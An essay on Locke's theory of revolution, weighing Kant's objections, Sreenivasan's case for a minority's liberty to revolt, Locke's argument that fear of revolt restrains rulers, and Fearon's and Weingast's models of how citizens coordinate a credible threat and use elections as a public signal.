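Kant's objection depends on his view of rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that my rights are claims on how other people behave, and that if I enforce them on my own, I impose my will and my interpretation of the situation on my equals. Only a public authority whose will is everyone's, and which is not a party to the dispute, can enforce rights without doing this. So nobody has rightful authority to enforce a right without a state or against one. Kant's objection would apply even to rebels who were right about all the facts and won without bloodshed.

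Kant thought that a ruler could do his subjects an injustice, and he found it "quite terrifying" that Hobbes denied this. He argued that subjects have rights they cannot give up and may say in public that the ruler is violating them, but that they may not use force. He called "freedom of the pen" the only safeguard of the people's rights. Like Locke, he did not think that success proved a revolution just. If the revolutions that gave Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain their admired constitutions had failed, he wrote, readers of their history would think that the founders had deserved execution as political criminals. He thought these peoples had done wrong even though they succeeded.

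Much of this criticism does not apply to Locke, who had already conceded that the people have no legal power over the king. In section 168 he denied that they are judges "by the Constitution of that Society" and derived their right from "a Law antecedent and paramount to all positive Laws of men". He also wrote in section 149 that their power cannot take effect "till the Government be dissolved". On this account there are never two heads of state at once, because the people act only after the ruler has forfeited his office. Kant's regress of judges is a good argument against a constitutional clause permitting rebellion, but Locke did not propose such a clause.

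A follower of Locke can also answer Kant with the rule that no one should judge his own cause, since the ruler is a party to the quarrel too and Kant always let him decide it. In section 13 Locke asked how government improves on the state of nature if one man who commands a multitude may judge in his own case. Kant preferred the ruler as judge because he controls enforcement, but a tyrant controls it as well. Kant also wrote that a subject who does not resist must be able to assume that his ruler means him no injustice. Locke's passenger bound for Algiers can no longer assume this, and if the captain also forbids the passengers to talk, Kant offers them no further remedy.

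Kant could answer that Locke still makes the people judges in their own cause, because they decide whether the ruler has forfeited his office, which is the point in dispute. Kant added that a people that breaks with its ruler cannot act as a commonwealth, because it has destroyed the old constitution and not yet made a new one. It can act only through factions, and each wrongs the others by forcing its plans on them. Locke left this difficulty open when he called a people without a government a confused multitude.

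Locke and Kant disagreed about a more basic question than revolution, which is whether people may act on their own judgement where there is no common authority. Locke thought that anyone in the state of nature may enforce the law of nature, so acting on one's own judgement there is dangerous but not wrong in itself. Kant thought it is always wrong. Locke's view is easier to accept when officials are about to kill someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Hobbes allowed a subject to resist imminent lethal harm, and it is hard to see how she wrongs her killers by acting on her own judgement. Kant's worry is much more plausible when the rebels set up a new government for everybody, including neighbours who never asked for one.

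### The majority or any wronged person

When Locke wrote that the people shall be judge, he may have meant that the majority decides for everyone or that each wronged person decides for himself. Passages in his writing support both readings.

| Section | What Locke wrote | Judge it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | "the Body of the People, or any single Man" may appeal to heaven when deprived of a right | Either |
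| 168 | The right "operates not" until "the Majority feel it" | Majority |
| 208 | A few oppressed men "have a right to defend themselves" | Individual |
| 230 | People seldom stir until the rulers' attempts are "sensible to the greater part" | Majority |
| 241 | "every Man is Judge for himself" | Individual |
| 242 | In doubtful cases "the proper Umpire" is the body of the people | Majority |
| 242 | If the prince declines that umpire, "the injured Party must judge for himself" | Individual, or the people as a whole |
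| 243 | The power each person gave up "can never revert to the Individuals again" while society lasts | Majority |

Sreenivasan (2024), a philosopher at Duke University, thinks Locke meant the majority. He regards the remark about "any single Man" as a famous slip, which the rest of the text and the logic of Locke's argument outweigh. On his reading, people who join a society give it their natural power to enforce the law of nature and cannot take it back. That power includes judging whether a government is tyrannical, and because the society decides by majority, this judgment belongs to the majority. Sreenivasan allows one exception, when something like a foreign conquest has broken up the society itself.

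In a note he adds that, for Locke, only express consent is irrevocable, and people who consent tacitly, by living under a country's laws, never become members of its society. They would therefore have no say in judging whether the country had become a tyranny. Since few people ever expressly consent to a government, the majority in Locke's theory might be the majority of a fairly small group.

The remark in section 168 is hard to dismiss as a slip, because Locke said much the same in sections 208 and 241. He also argued in section 168 that people "cannot part with" the judgement of whether to appeal to heaven, because it is beyond a man's power to give anyone else "a liberty to destroy him". This reason applies to each individual. If I cannot hand over my right to save my own life, I cannot have surrendered it to a majority when I joined the society. Section 230 and the end of section 168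 are weak evidence that the judgement belongs to the majority, since they make better sense as predictions of when people will revolt.

The passages that do favour the majority are sections 242 and 243, and neither takes away a right of self-defence. In section 242 Locke considered a quarrel between a prince and "some of the People" over a matter of great consequence on which the law is silent or doubtful. He thought the whole people should settle it because they had given the prince his trust and knew how far they meant it to extend. If the prince agrees to this and the people side with him, those who complained have had a hearing on earth and should accept the result. Section 243 concerns the power to set up a legislative, a power no individual ever had alone.

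Most of the evidence fits Mack's division between the individual's right of self-defence and the majority's right to replace the government, with the majority also settling doubtful questions about the trust. Sreenivasan may therefore be wrong to deny the individual any judgement. On either reading, though, he is right about the point most important to his argument, that Locke did not allow a minority to overthrow a government most citizens wanted to keep.

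### Sreenivasan's case for a minority's liberty to revolt

Sreenivasan thinks this restriction is a mistake that philosophers still make. His example is Massimo Renzo, who wrote in 2020 about what he called ordinary oppression, under regimes such as Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's in Egypt after the 2013 coup. These regimes oppress their people but do not create the kind of humanitarian emergency that would permit foreign armies to intervene uninvited. Revolutions against them usually begin with a small vanguard, and Renzo argued that the vanguard needs the consent of the rest of the community or, if it cannot ask, good grounds to presume it. Sreenivasan treats this as a modern form of Locke's position. He assumes that the vanguard is a minority and that Renzo would accept the consent of a majority, since requiring everyone's would make revolution impossible.

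To isolate the disagreement, Sreenivasan supposes that all the citizens agree on what tyranny is, but only a minority sincerely and correctly believes that its government is tyrannical. The majority denies this. He then asks whether the majority's mistake leaves the minority with a duty not to revolt. If the minority has no such duty, it has what he calls a liberty to revolt. This is less than a full permission, because a revolt might still be wrong for other reasons.

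His answer depends on why anyone should abide by a majority decision. Sreenivasan argues that Locke's position requires what he calls unconditional majority rule, under which majority decisions bind everyone whatever the circumstances. Under conditional majority rule, a majority decision gives people a reason to comply only if certain background conditions hold. Where those conditions fail, the majority cannot veto a minority's judgement of tyranny.

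His first condition, which nobody could reject, is that a majority cannot ignore some of the valid votes and still call the result the decision of the majority. He then argues for at least five more substantial conditions: universal suffrage, the absence of slavery, and freedom of speech, the press and association.

Universal suffrage and the absence of slavery concern who takes part. A country where only men vote is coherent, and its majorities can reach definite decisions, but the men's votes give the women no good reason to obey. Sreenivasan thinks that if a group of women rises against a tyranny, it makes no difference that most of the men approve of the regime. The same is true of enslaved people and the free majority. He leaves open whether a slaveholding society's decisions on unrelated matters bind its free members.

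The freedoms of speech, press and association work differently because they affect how well anyone can judge. If a government censors the news and breaks up meetings, the majority's approval of it is uninformed. Sreenivasan concludes that no citizen has to defer to that approval on the question of tyranny, so the rebels can come from any part of society, including the part that votes. He argues that an uninformed majority verdict lacks the moral force to outweigh people's reasons for resisting a real tyranny. He adds that one argument for majority rule, that majorities are more likely to be right, also assumes that voters know what is going on.

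Some legal theorists would add to this list of freedoms. Ronald Dworkin, who thought majority rule had no automatic moral advantage without them, included freedom of religion, the right to marry and perhaps a wide right to privacy. Sreenivasan does not commit himself to the longer list. He accepts that a majority may sometimes be able to block a revolt when every condition holds.

The argument is stronger than its modest conclusion suggests, because the rulers who most deserve a revolution usually destroy the conditions under which a majority could judge them. Locke's list of breaches includes rigging elections and preventing an assembly from debating freely. A king who does these things has damaged the majority's means of forming a view of him, so it would be odd to let him plead that the majority had no complaint. Nobody votes on whether to revolt, either. The majority's opinion usually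 has to be inferred from most people's silence, and under censorship people stay quiet whether they are content or afraid.

The weak point is the supposition that the minority is correct. Zealots also believe that their government is a tyranny, and every country falls short of perfect press freedom, so almost any faction could claim that the majority's opinion does not count. Sreenivasan partly answers this. A failed condition removes the majority's veto but does not make the government a tyranny, so a faction that is wrong about the tyranny gains nothing from the failure. He also says that the freedoms must "substantially" fail, but he does not specify how badly. He grants that real uncertainty about who is right may justify extra safeguards, such as a strict requirement to try everything else first. A majority veto would be a crude safeguard against zealots, but anyone who rejects it should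 offer another.

Sreenivasan agrees with the political theorist Michael Walzer that citizens may sometimes overthrow a regime that outsiders must leave alone. Under ordinary oppression, Sreenivasan holds, the majority can still veto foreign intervention, so it is wrong for another state to invade if most citizens object, even where they cannot forbid a revolt by their fellow citizens. He infers that a government's legitimacy towards its citizens differs from its legitimacy towards other states, since it can lose one and keep the other.

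### A persecuted minority whose neighbours approve

Imagine a country in which one person in ten belongs to a minority religion. The government seizes the minority's houses, closes its places of worship and orders the courts to throw out its lawsuits. The rest of the population knows this and is glad.

Sreenivasan argues that if members of the minority cannot vote, the majority's approval gives them no reason to submit. If they can vote but the government censors every report of the seizures, the majority's approval still has no authority over them, and a member of the majority who learned the truth could join their revolt on the same terms.

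The case is hardest when the political process works. The minority votes, publishes newspapers and holds meetings, but loses every vote by nine to one. None of Sreenivasan's listed conditions has failed, so his argument does not establish that the minority may revolt. He leaves room for other conditions, and Dworkin's freedom of religion would cover this case. But once the list includes every right that a majority might be tempted to violate, it amounts to a theory of tyranny, and the remarks about how majorities reach decisions add little.

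Locke thought people should not be judges in their own cause. A majority that is moving into confiscated houses is plainly a party to the dispute, so it makes a poor umpire for the same reason the king does. In any case, section 242 calls for an umpire only where the law is silent or doubtful, and the law is not in doubt when a government takes people's homes and shuts the courts to them. Under section 208, the victims may defend themselves and recover their property by force, even if their neighbours disagree.

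On the strict majority reading, Locke would have to tell them to submit until the neighbours changed their minds, which is very hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can give another person the power to destroy him. The reading that lets individuals keep their right of self-defence gives a much better result, but it is harder to sustain as more people exercise that right. One family defending its house is not a revolution, but a million people defending their houses against the police and the army are fighting a civil war, and they may be unable to make themselves safe without bringing down the government.

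Suppose a persecuted minority overthrows a regime that nine people out of ten wanted. Locke would not let the minority choose the next government alone, because he gave that choice to the society as a whole, which would probably vote the persecutors back in. Sreenivasan does not solve this problem. He argues only that a minority may be free to overthrow a tyranny, and a liberty to overthrow a government does not include a right to replace it. The victors could refuse to hand back power until their neighbours accepted guarantees for the minority's safety, but they would then be ruling most of the population without its consent.

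## Locke's argument that the prospect of revolt restrains rulers

In sections 223 to 230 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argued that people who know they may replace a government that betrays them will seldom do it, and that rulers will be less likely to give them cause if they know of this right too. He was answering the worry that it is reckless to tell people about the right, because they might try to use it whenever taxes go up. A royalist could share this worry even while granting that the people may judge their rulers.

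### Whether the doctrine causes disorder

Locke stated the worry in two forms. In section 223, his opponents object that the people are "ignorant, and always discontented", so a government that rests on their opinion is bound to fall. In section 224, they object that his doctrine "lays a ferment for frequent rebellion".

Locke thought the complaint about the people's character was the reverse of the truth. People cling to their old forms of government, he wrote, and will hardly agree to mend faults that everybody admits. As evidence, he noted that the English had come back to king, lords and commons after every upheaval.

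This evidence supports less than Locke wanted. He was sixteen when the victors in a civil war beheaded Charles I, and England then had no king for eleven years. The return of the monarchy in 1660 suggests that the English were attached to their constitution, but not that they were slow to take up arms. Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) with the same war in mind, thought people were very quick to take offence. He described their passions and self-love as "multiplying glasses", through which "every little payment appeareth a great grievance".

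Locke denied in section 224 that his doctrine would cause more revolts than any other. He argued that people who suffer enough under a king will throw him off when they get the chance, even if preachers call kings "sons of Jupiter", and that the chance usually comes soon. In section 225 he added that people put up with great mistakes and rise only after a long train of abuses. In section 230 he said that a "busy head, or turbulent spirit" who wants a new government for his own reasons may stir up trouble whenever he likes, but will only ruin himself, because nobody will follow him while most people have no grievance.

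The claim that people revolt under any doctrine is the most doubtful of these. Hobbes held that "the actions of men proceed from their opinions". He thought a frequent cause of rebellion against kings was the reading of Greek and Roman authors, who taught young men that they could lawfully kill a king if they first called him a tyrant. He compared the effect of such books to the bite of a mad dog. Locke may be right about starving or terrorised people, who know they are suffering without being taught any doctrine. But most of the American colonists of 1776 were not starving or terrorised, and their Congress used Locke's reasoning and some of his phrases to justify its revolt. The doctrine at least helped them explain to one another and to the world why they were entitled to fight.

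### The best fence against rebellion

In section 226 Locke went further and claimed that his doctrine would prevent rebellion. This is the restraint claim, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. To rebel is to bring back force in opposition to the laws.
2. Those in power are the likeliest to do this, because they can claim authority, have force in their hands and live among flatterers.
3. The best way to prevent an evil is "to shew them the danger and injustice of it" who are most tempted to commit it.
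4. Rulers learn of both the danger and the injustice from the doctrine that the people may set up a new legislative when their trust is broken.

Locke concluded that the doctrine is "the best fence against rebellion, and the probablest means to hinder it". He left the fourth premise unstated, but the argument needs it.

The definition of "rebellion" in the first premise can look like a trick, because Locke answered opponents who feared risings by subjects with a sense of the word in which the usual rebel is the king. VoegelinView's *Redefining Rebellion* regards this as a sleight of hand, and adds that Locke's theory has allowed later innovators to justify the kind of change his own definition condemns.

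Locke saw the ambiguity, because in section 228 he turned to opponents who meant "civil wars, or intestine broils". His fence guards against these too if popular risings mostly follow abuses by rulers, since a king who does not abuse his power gives the people nothing to rise against. Locke believed that most risings do follow such abuses, but he did not prove it. In section 230 he granted that the "pride, ambition, and turbulency of private men" had sometimes caused great disorders, and he left it to "impartial history" to determine whether rulers or peoples had begun the trouble more often. If ambitious private men usually began it, better-behaved kings would not bring much more peace.

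Sections 224 and 226 also seem to conflict. If people revolt under any doctrine, it is hard to see how teaching one doctrine instead of another could prevent revolts. The conflict disappears if Locke had different audiences in mind. Oppressed people do not need to hear that they are oppressed, but a king whose clergy preach that nobody may ever resist him may wrongly think he is safe. Locke wrote in section 218 that princes often persuade themselves, or let others flatter them into believing, that they are "uncapable of controul". On this reading, the doctrine can restrain a king by correcting his estimate of the danger, even if it does not make revolt any more likely.

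Tarcov argues that the structure of Locke's case for resistance shows him to be "more consistent and more radical than is usually supposed". Sections 224 and 226 illustrate the consistency. The radicalism is clearest in Locke's use of the word "rebellion". Tarcov's notes refer to a passage in which Hobbes called rebellion, meaning subjects' rejection of their sovereign, a relapse into the condition of war. Locke kept the idea that rebellion brings back war but applied it to sovereigns. In section 227 he called legislators who use force against the people's liberties rebels "with the greatest aggravation", because the people had appointed them as protectors. Locke also told royalists that the most likely rebel was the king, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to calm them by saying that the people are patient.

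### The injustice and the danger

Locke wanted rulers to see that using force against the laws is both unjust and dangerous. A king who accepts that it is unjust will hold back even when he is sure of winning. The danger can restrain a king who thinks God has entitled him to do as he likes, provided it outweighs what he hopes to gain.

The moral reason can help restrain a king who does wrong with a clear conscience because his clergy have told him he is above the law. But if a king knows he is doing wrong and does not care, only the danger of revolt can restrain him.

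A person can accept that the danger of revolt restrains kings without believing in a right of revolution. Hobbes and Filmer both denied that subjects were entitled to rebel, but both recognized the danger. Hobbes listed rebellion among the natural punishments for bad conduct, so that careless government leads to revolt much as intemperance leads to disease, and he added that the natural punishment for rebellion is slaughter. Filmer wrote that even the most wicked tyrant knows he is mortal and that his humblest subject may find a way to take revenge.

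Still, belief in a right to revolt can add to the danger a ruler faces. People who think they are in the right are probably more willing to risk their lives. A king also has more to lose if his people believe they may punish or depose him once he is defeated. Locke came close to this point when he argued against William Barclay, a Scottish defender of absolute monarchy. Barclay allowed an oppressed people to defend itself but not to attack or punish its king, except in two extreme cases in which he ceased to be king. Locke replied in section 235 that a man who meets an attack with only a shield, and no sword "to abate the confidence and force of the assailant", will not resist for long. Locke was writing about how to win a fight, but his point also applies to deterrence. Under Barclay's rules, a king who tried to oppress his people and failed would usually keep his crown, so he would risk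 little by trying.

### A simple model of the threat

Locke did not say how great the danger of revolt must be to restrain a ruler. As an illustration that is not Locke's own, suppose a ruler gains 10 by abusing his power and loses 50 if the people overthrow him. If he governs well, he gains nothing extra and stays safe. If *p* is the chance that abuse leads to his overthrow, abuse is worth 10 − 50*p* to him on average, which is negative only if *p* is greater than 0.2.

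The people overthrow him only if they attempt a revolt and it succeeds. If they attempt one half the time, and half of their attempts succeed, then *p* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. His average loss is 12.5, which is more than the 10 he gains, so the threat deters him. He would get away with the abuse three times out of four, but he has much more to lose than to gain.

Hobbes reasoned similarly about ordinary crime, writing that a penalty smaller than the benefit of breaking the law is "rather the price or redemption than the punishment of a crime". If the chance of overthrow in the example were only 0.1, the average loss would be 5, and the ruler could accept the risk of revolt because the abuse would still be profitable.

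The example depends on the ruler judging the danger correctly and acting on his judgement. Some rulers do neither. Few kings have had better reason than James II to know what their subjects might do, since his father, Charles I, had been beheaded, yet he still lost his throne. Locke claimed only that the doctrine makes abuse less likely, so one reckless king does not refute him. But he gave no example of a king whom the threat had restrained. Such examples are hard to find, because when a king quietly drops a plan, there is no war for historians to record.

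### The cost of the people's patience

Locke answered the charge of disorder by reassuring royalists that the people are "not apt to stir", but this patience also gives a king less reason to fear them. Suppose the people attempt a revolt after only three in ten abuses and succeed in half of their attempts. The chance of overthrow falls to 0.15 and the ruler's average loss to 7.5, so the ruler gains from the abuse.

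Patience can also make a revolt less likely to succeed, since it gives a ruler time to take control of the courts, the assembly and the army. Locke knew that people might act too late. In section 220 he wrote that if they may set up a new legislative only after they have lost the old one, they are being told to "first be slaves, and then to take care of their liberty". He called this mockery and concluded that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. But this right will not restrain a ruler who expects people to wait too long to use it.

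Tarcov mentions in a note that Americans argued about this before their revolution. A loyalist writing as Massachusettensis denied that the colonists could see or feel any oppression. John Adams, writing as Novanglus, answered that the people may see and feel a calamity only "too late", even though a few had foreseen it. Adams was probably right that a few people usually notice first, but by Locke's account most people will not follow them until they feel the mischief themselves.

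A careful ruler can take advantage of this delay by abusing his power in small steps. Suppose he divides the abuse into five steps worth 2 each, and the first four each carry a 1 per cent chance of overthrow. He takes those four because the average loss from each is only 0.5. If the fifth step would make the pattern obvious and raise the chance to 25 per cent, he would be risking an average loss of 12.5 for a gain of 2. The prospect of revolt therefore stops him from taking the fifth step, but only after he has gained 8 of the 10 he wanted.

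Locke has a good reply to part of this objection. A threat of revolt restrains a ruler only if he is safer when he governs well, and a patient people gives him that safety. Suppose instead that the people are so excitable that they overthrow even good rulers one time in ten. A ruler who governs well now loses 5 on average. If the chance of overthrow after an abuse is still 0.25, a ruler who abuses his power loses only 2.5 on average, because the gain of 10 makes up for most of the loss. He does better by abusing his power, even though he is no less likely to be overthrown for it than when the threat worked.

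If the people were as fickle as Locke's opponents said, fear of them would give kings little reason to behave well. The prospect of revolt restrains rulers only if people rise readily against bad rulers but not against good ones, and Locke's evidence shows at best that they are slow to rise.

### Rulers who repress instead of reforming

A ruler who fears revolt can continue his abuses and spend some of what he gains from them on spies, prisons and guards. Suppose this costs him 4 and reduces the chance of overthrow from 0.25 to 0.1. His average result is then 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, compared with 0 if he governed well. The people now suffer repression as well as abuse, and would have been better off if he had never feared them. If repression cost him 6 instead, he would lose 1 on average and would do better to reform. Whether the threat of revolt helps the people therefore depends heavily on how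 much it costs him to suppress them.

Locke acknowledged in section 218 that a prince "has it in his hands to terrify or suppress opposers", but he did not return to this point when he called his doctrine the best fence against rebellion.

Hobbes thought that much of what subjects call oppression comes from their own resistance. He argued that rulers gain nothing by weakening their people, but must take what they can in peacetime because subjects are so unwilling to pay for their own defence. He also advised sovereigns not to buy off ambitious opponents. Each man rewarded would encourage several more, like the heads of the Hydra, so it was better to oppose such men early, while the danger was small. He did want sovereigns to listen to complaints from the provinces, as long as nobody challenged the sovereign's essential rights. A ruler who followed this advice might lower a tax when his subjects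 petitioned him, but he would arrest their leaders if they claimed a right to remove him.

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British statesman Edmund Burke called the dethroning of kings a question of "probable consequences, rather than of positive rights". "Kings will be tyrants from policy," he warned, "when subjects are rebels from principle." His warning applies even to a king who has no wish to abuse his power, because if he thinks his subjects may overthrow him anyway, he has a reason to repress them first.

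Locke could answer that subjects may remove a king only if he breaks his trust, so a king who keeps it has nothing to fear. This gives his doctrine an advantage over a general taste for revolt, because the king knows how to stay safe. But the king will feel safe only if he also believes his subjects will judge him fairly, and Locke made them the judges without guaranteeing their fairness. Repression can also backfire, since people may see it as another abuse and become more willing to revolt.

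Locke wrote in section 222 that a prince who has once tried to corrupt elections can no longer be trusted. This rule may discourage a first offence, but it gives a prince who has already offended less reason to reform. If his subjects agree with Locke, he may lose his throne whether he stops or not, so he might as well carry on and spend what he can on guards. To persuade him to stop, the people would have to credibly promise to leave him alone if he reformed, and Locke did not say how they could.

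### The risk of anarchy

Fear of revolt may restrain some kings, but it will sometimes fail, and civil war may follow. Hobbes and Filmer thought this risk outweighed anything the people could hope to gain, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Undue Risk Argument. Hobbes wrote that the worst harm any government can do to its people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war, or of life among "masterless men" with no law to keep them from plunder and revenge. He admitted that unlimited power might have bad consequences, but thought the consequences of lacking it were much worse.

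Filmer tried to settle the matter by asking under which kind of government the most subjects had lost their lives, and he took Rome as his example. In the struggle between the generals Marius and Sulla, he wrote, Sulla's side alone put to death 90 senators, 15 consuls, 2,600 gentlemen and 100,000 others. He doubted that all the tyrannical emperors together had shed a quarter of the blood that Romans shed in the last century of the republic. He thought that a tyrant is usually cruel only to the men who offend him, and that he will protect most of his subjects out of self-interest because he needs them to fight his wars and pay his taxes.

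The republican Algernon Sidney replied to Filmer in a chapter called *The Mischiefs and Cruelties proceeding from Tyranny*, observing that popular governments could use the same excuse, since they too sometimes harm a private person by mistake. Locke has a further reply. Filmer compared monarchies with republics, but Locke's doctrine does not require a republic, so Filmer would have had to show that a monarchy whose subjects may resist is bloodier than one whose subjects may not. Rome offers little evidence on that question, since Marius and Sulla were commanders fighting each other for power. As for the tyrant's self-interest, Locke wrote in section 93 that a man also looks after his working animals for the profit they bring him. Such an owner will keep the animals from hurting one another, but they have no protection from him.

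Locke answered the fear of civil war directly in section 228. His opponents might as well forbid people to fight off robbers and pirates, he wrote, "because this may occasion disorder or bloodshed". If harm follows, the blame belongs to the attacker and not to the person defending himself. He asked what sort of peace it would be if the lamb let the wolf tear its throat without resisting. He also mocked passive obedience, the royalist doctrine that subjects must suffer a king's injustice without resisting. His example was Polyphemus, the one-eyed giant in Homer's *Odyssey* who traps Ulysses and his men in a cave and eats them. No doubt Ulysses, "who was a prudent man, preached up passive obedience", Locke wrote, and explained to his men how important peace was to mankind.

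This is a good answer about blame, but it does not show that resistance does more good than harm. A passenger who shoots at a highwayman from a crowded coach is not to blame for the robbery, but he may put the other passengers in more danger than if he had handed over his purse. Locke came closer to weighing the harms in section 229, where he asked whether mankind is better off if the people are "always exposed to the boundless will of tyranny" or if their rulers are "sometimes liable to be opposed". The wording favours his side because it compares a permanent evil with an occasional one. Hobbes would have objected that "opposed" understates the harm of a civil war.

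Locke's claim that fear of revolt restrains rulers is a better reply to Hobbes and Filmer than his comparison of tyrants to robbers. If that fear keeps most rulers from abusing their power, the people get most of the benefit of a right to revolt without fighting. Hobbes and Filmer counted the civil wars but not the abuses that fear had prevented. They can answer that where the threat fails, the people suffer both the abuse and the war. The comparison therefore depends on how often the threat works and how bad the wars are when it fails, and comparing a single terrible tyrant with a single terrible civil war can't settle either question.

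Polyphemus's cave is an unusually easy case for Locke, because Ulysses and his men would have died if they had obeyed. Subjects whose king collects an illegal tax have far more to lose by fighting. Even Ulysses did not resist at once. In Homer's story, he thinks of killing the sleeping giant but realises that only Polyphemus can move the stone blocking the door. Polyphemus eats two more of the men the next morning before Ulysses thinks of blinding him, and the survivors get out when the giant opens the cave for his sheep.

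## How people coordinate a credible threat of revolt

Locke expected a people to revolt once the majority felt its ruler's abuses and grew weary of them. But even a weary majority may do nothing, because anyone who rebels alone will probably die. Locke recognized this danger for a few oppressed men, but the same fear can stop a whole people if each person thinks only a few others would join.

### A hundred angry citizens

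Imagine a country of 100 citizens who all want their ruler gone. It takes 40 of them to unseat him, and each will join a revolt only if he expects at least 39 others to join. This is a coordination problem. All 100 will revolt if everyone expects enough others to come out, but none will if everyone expects the rest to stay at home. Either expectation turns out to be correct, and the citizens are equally angry in both cases.

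People who know that the others are angry may still not revolt, because each needs to expect company. Suppose each of 100 citizens gets a private letter truthfully reporting that all of them would join a revolt if they expected company. A woman who reads hers can't tell whether the other 99 got letters too, and without letters they may well stay at home. If somebody reads the letter aloud in the main square with everyone present, she knows that the others heard it and that they saw her hear it, so she has a much better reason to expect company.

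A ruler can deter revolt by making people less sure that others will join. Suppose 40 of his 100 subjects could unseat him, and one of them will go out only if she is at least 80 per cent sure that 39 others will. He can keep her at home by reducing her confidence to just below 80 per cent, perhaps by closing a newspaper and putting informers in the taverns. He doesn't have to win her over, or lock up 61 people so that too few are left to unseat him.

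### Limits that citizens defend together

The political scientist James Fearon built a series of models of when a threat of revolt is credible. The first, in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), covers the easiest case, in which everyone can see everything the ruler does. Each year the ruler collects revenue *v*, gives some of it to *n* citizens and keeps the rest. Each citizen then decides whether to protest, at a personal cost *c*. If at least *k* of them protest, the ruler loses office and gets nothing from then on. Everyone values next year's income at a fraction *δ* of this year's.

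In one stable outcome the ruler takes everything and nobody protests, since a lone protester would pay *c* and change nothing. In another, the citizens have an understanding about what each of them is due, and they all protest if the ruler gives anyone less. This second outcome requires two conditions:

1. The ruler must do better by keeping the bargain than by taking everything once and losing office. If the citizens are due *X* a year in total, keeping the bargain is worth (*v* − *X*)/(1 − *δ*) to him and breaking it is worth *v*, so *X* can be at most *δv*.
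2. Each citizen must gain enough from restoring the bargain to be worth the cost of a protest. A citizen who is due *x* a year will protest only if *x* is at least *c*(1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

Suppose there are 100 citizens, *v* is 100 and *δ* is 0.9. The citizens can get at most 90 a year between them, or 0.9 each. The ruler keeps 10 a year, which over time is worth 100 to him, the same as he would get by seizing one year's revenue. A citizen's future share is worth 8.1, so he will protest if it costs him no more than that. Fearon pointed out that, under the second condition, the people who get least from a regime would not fight just to restore it.

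A citizen might still stay at home and let the others take the risk. In the model, each citizen turns out because the citizens have a joint reputation to protect. If anyone stays at home, they all expect no more protests, and the ruler takes everything from then on. Fearon admitted that this is hard to believe of a large population, in which nobody would notice one absentee. He suggested that the "citizens" might instead be groups that already know how to get their members to act. He also noted that protesting gets safer as the crowd grows, and that it may even have been fun during Ukraine's Orange Revolution, the mass protests against a fraudulent election in the winter of 2004–05.

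This model builds on a 1997 model by the political scientist Barry Weingast, which has two groups of citizens and a sovereign. As Fearon describes it, the sovereign can violate the rights of either group. A group loses something by challenging the sovereign, and a challenge works only if both groups join, so the unharmed group is tempted to stay out. In Weingast's efficient outcome it joins anyway, because if it abandons the other group now, the other group won't help it later, and the sovereign can then abuse both. The groups can cooperate without sharing any values, as long as they agree on which acts they will resist together.

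Weingast's model makes Locke's point about threatening precedents more exact. The dangerous precedent is other subjects' failure to help a group the ruler has wronged, since it shows him that he can act against his subjects one group at a time.

The arrangement protects only people whose help the others need. Weingast's two groups need each other because neither can win alone. But in the country of 100 citizens, any 40 can unseat the ruler, so the other 90 could safely leave out a minority of ten. Fearon's model has stable outcomes in which at least *k* citizens defend one another's shares and everyone else gets nothing. The smaller *k* is, the more each insider can get. Fearon compared this with countries where a small group can seize the state in a coup while most of the population is rural, divided and unable to organise. A persecuted religious minority whose neighbours approve of the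 persecution is in the same position as those left out.

### Private grievances and bad luck

In a real country, a farmer knows his own tax bill but not those of people a hundred miles away. Fearon therefore changed the model so that each citizen sees only what he gets. If each citizen protests only in years when the ruler cheats him, the ruler can cheat one man, who protests alone and achieves nothing. Since the ruler could do this to anyone, nobody's share is safe, and the only stable outcome without revolts is for the ruler to take everything.

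Citizens could stop a ruler from cheating them one by one by agreeing that all of them will rise whenever they see a single person protest. Fearon showed that this works in theory, but he didn't think one protester could reliably start a revolution in a large country, where the police can deal with the protester before anyone else hears of it. If outsiders notice a protest only once it reaches some minimum size greater than one, the ruler can again cheat people one by one.

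People may not even know whether the ruler has wronged them, since a bad year can come from theft or from a poor harvest. Fearon isolated this problem by imagining a single citizen who can unseat the ruler without help. The citizen receives what the ruler gave him with probability *α*, and otherwise bad luck leaves him with nothing. If he forgave bad years, the ruler would steal and blame the weather, so he has to rebel after every bad year, even when the ruler was honest. The ruler therefore expects to lose office soon whatever he does, which makes honesty less attractive to him, so the citizen has to let him keep more.

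If *v* is 100, *δ* is 0.9, *α* is 0.8 and rebelling costs 20, a citizen who could see what the ruler did would average up to 72 a year. A citizen who can see only his own fortunes averages at most 53.6. Of the 18.4 difference, he loses 4 by rebelling one year in five and 14.4 by having to leave more to the ruler. Locke's passenger bound for Algiers had many days at sea to work out whether cross winds or the captain's plan explained the ship's course. This citizen has to decide after one bad year, so the model is harsher than Locke's account, in which the people wait for a pattern.

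### Elections as a public signal

Fearon thought that earlier theorists had failed to explain why anyone would need elections, since a threat of revolt that can force a ruler to hold them could seemingly force him to govern well without them. He argued that elections help because everyone can see whether one has taken place. Citizens in different towns may disagree about whether taxes are fair, but they all know when election day passes without a vote. A cancelled election therefore works like the letter read aloud in the square. Each citizen knows that the other 99 have noticed, and if they all understand that this is the moment to protest, each has good reason to expect 39 others to join. A blatantly rigged election gives them the same signal.

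The vote also combines what people know privately. Citizens who have received their due support the ruler and the others oppose him, so everyone can see from the count how many he has cheated. Everyone can also see if he loses and refuses to leave. In the model with bad luck, an election lets the citizen dismiss a ruler after a bad year without fighting him, which avoids the loss of 4 in the example and raises the citizen's average to 57.6. It doesn't recover the other 14.4, because voters who can't tell theft from bad luck will still remove some honest rulers.

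This is another reason to take Locke's list of breaches seriously, since obstructing a parliament and openly rigging an election are among the few abuses that a whole country can notice at once. Fearon's argument also supports fixed dates. If a king can choose when parliament meets, as Charles II did, people can honestly disagree about whether he has waited too long, and there is no particular day on which they all know to act.

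Fearon thought subtle fraud was the weak point of this solution. A ruler can accuse one opponent of a crime, have friends buy a television station, pack the electoral commission and add votes in a few districts. Citizens then form different impressions of whether the election was fair, so they again have only private signals to act on. His example in 2006 was Vladimir Putin's gradual weakening of Russian democracy. Small steps keep the risk of each move low, and they also leave people unsure how others have interpreted them.

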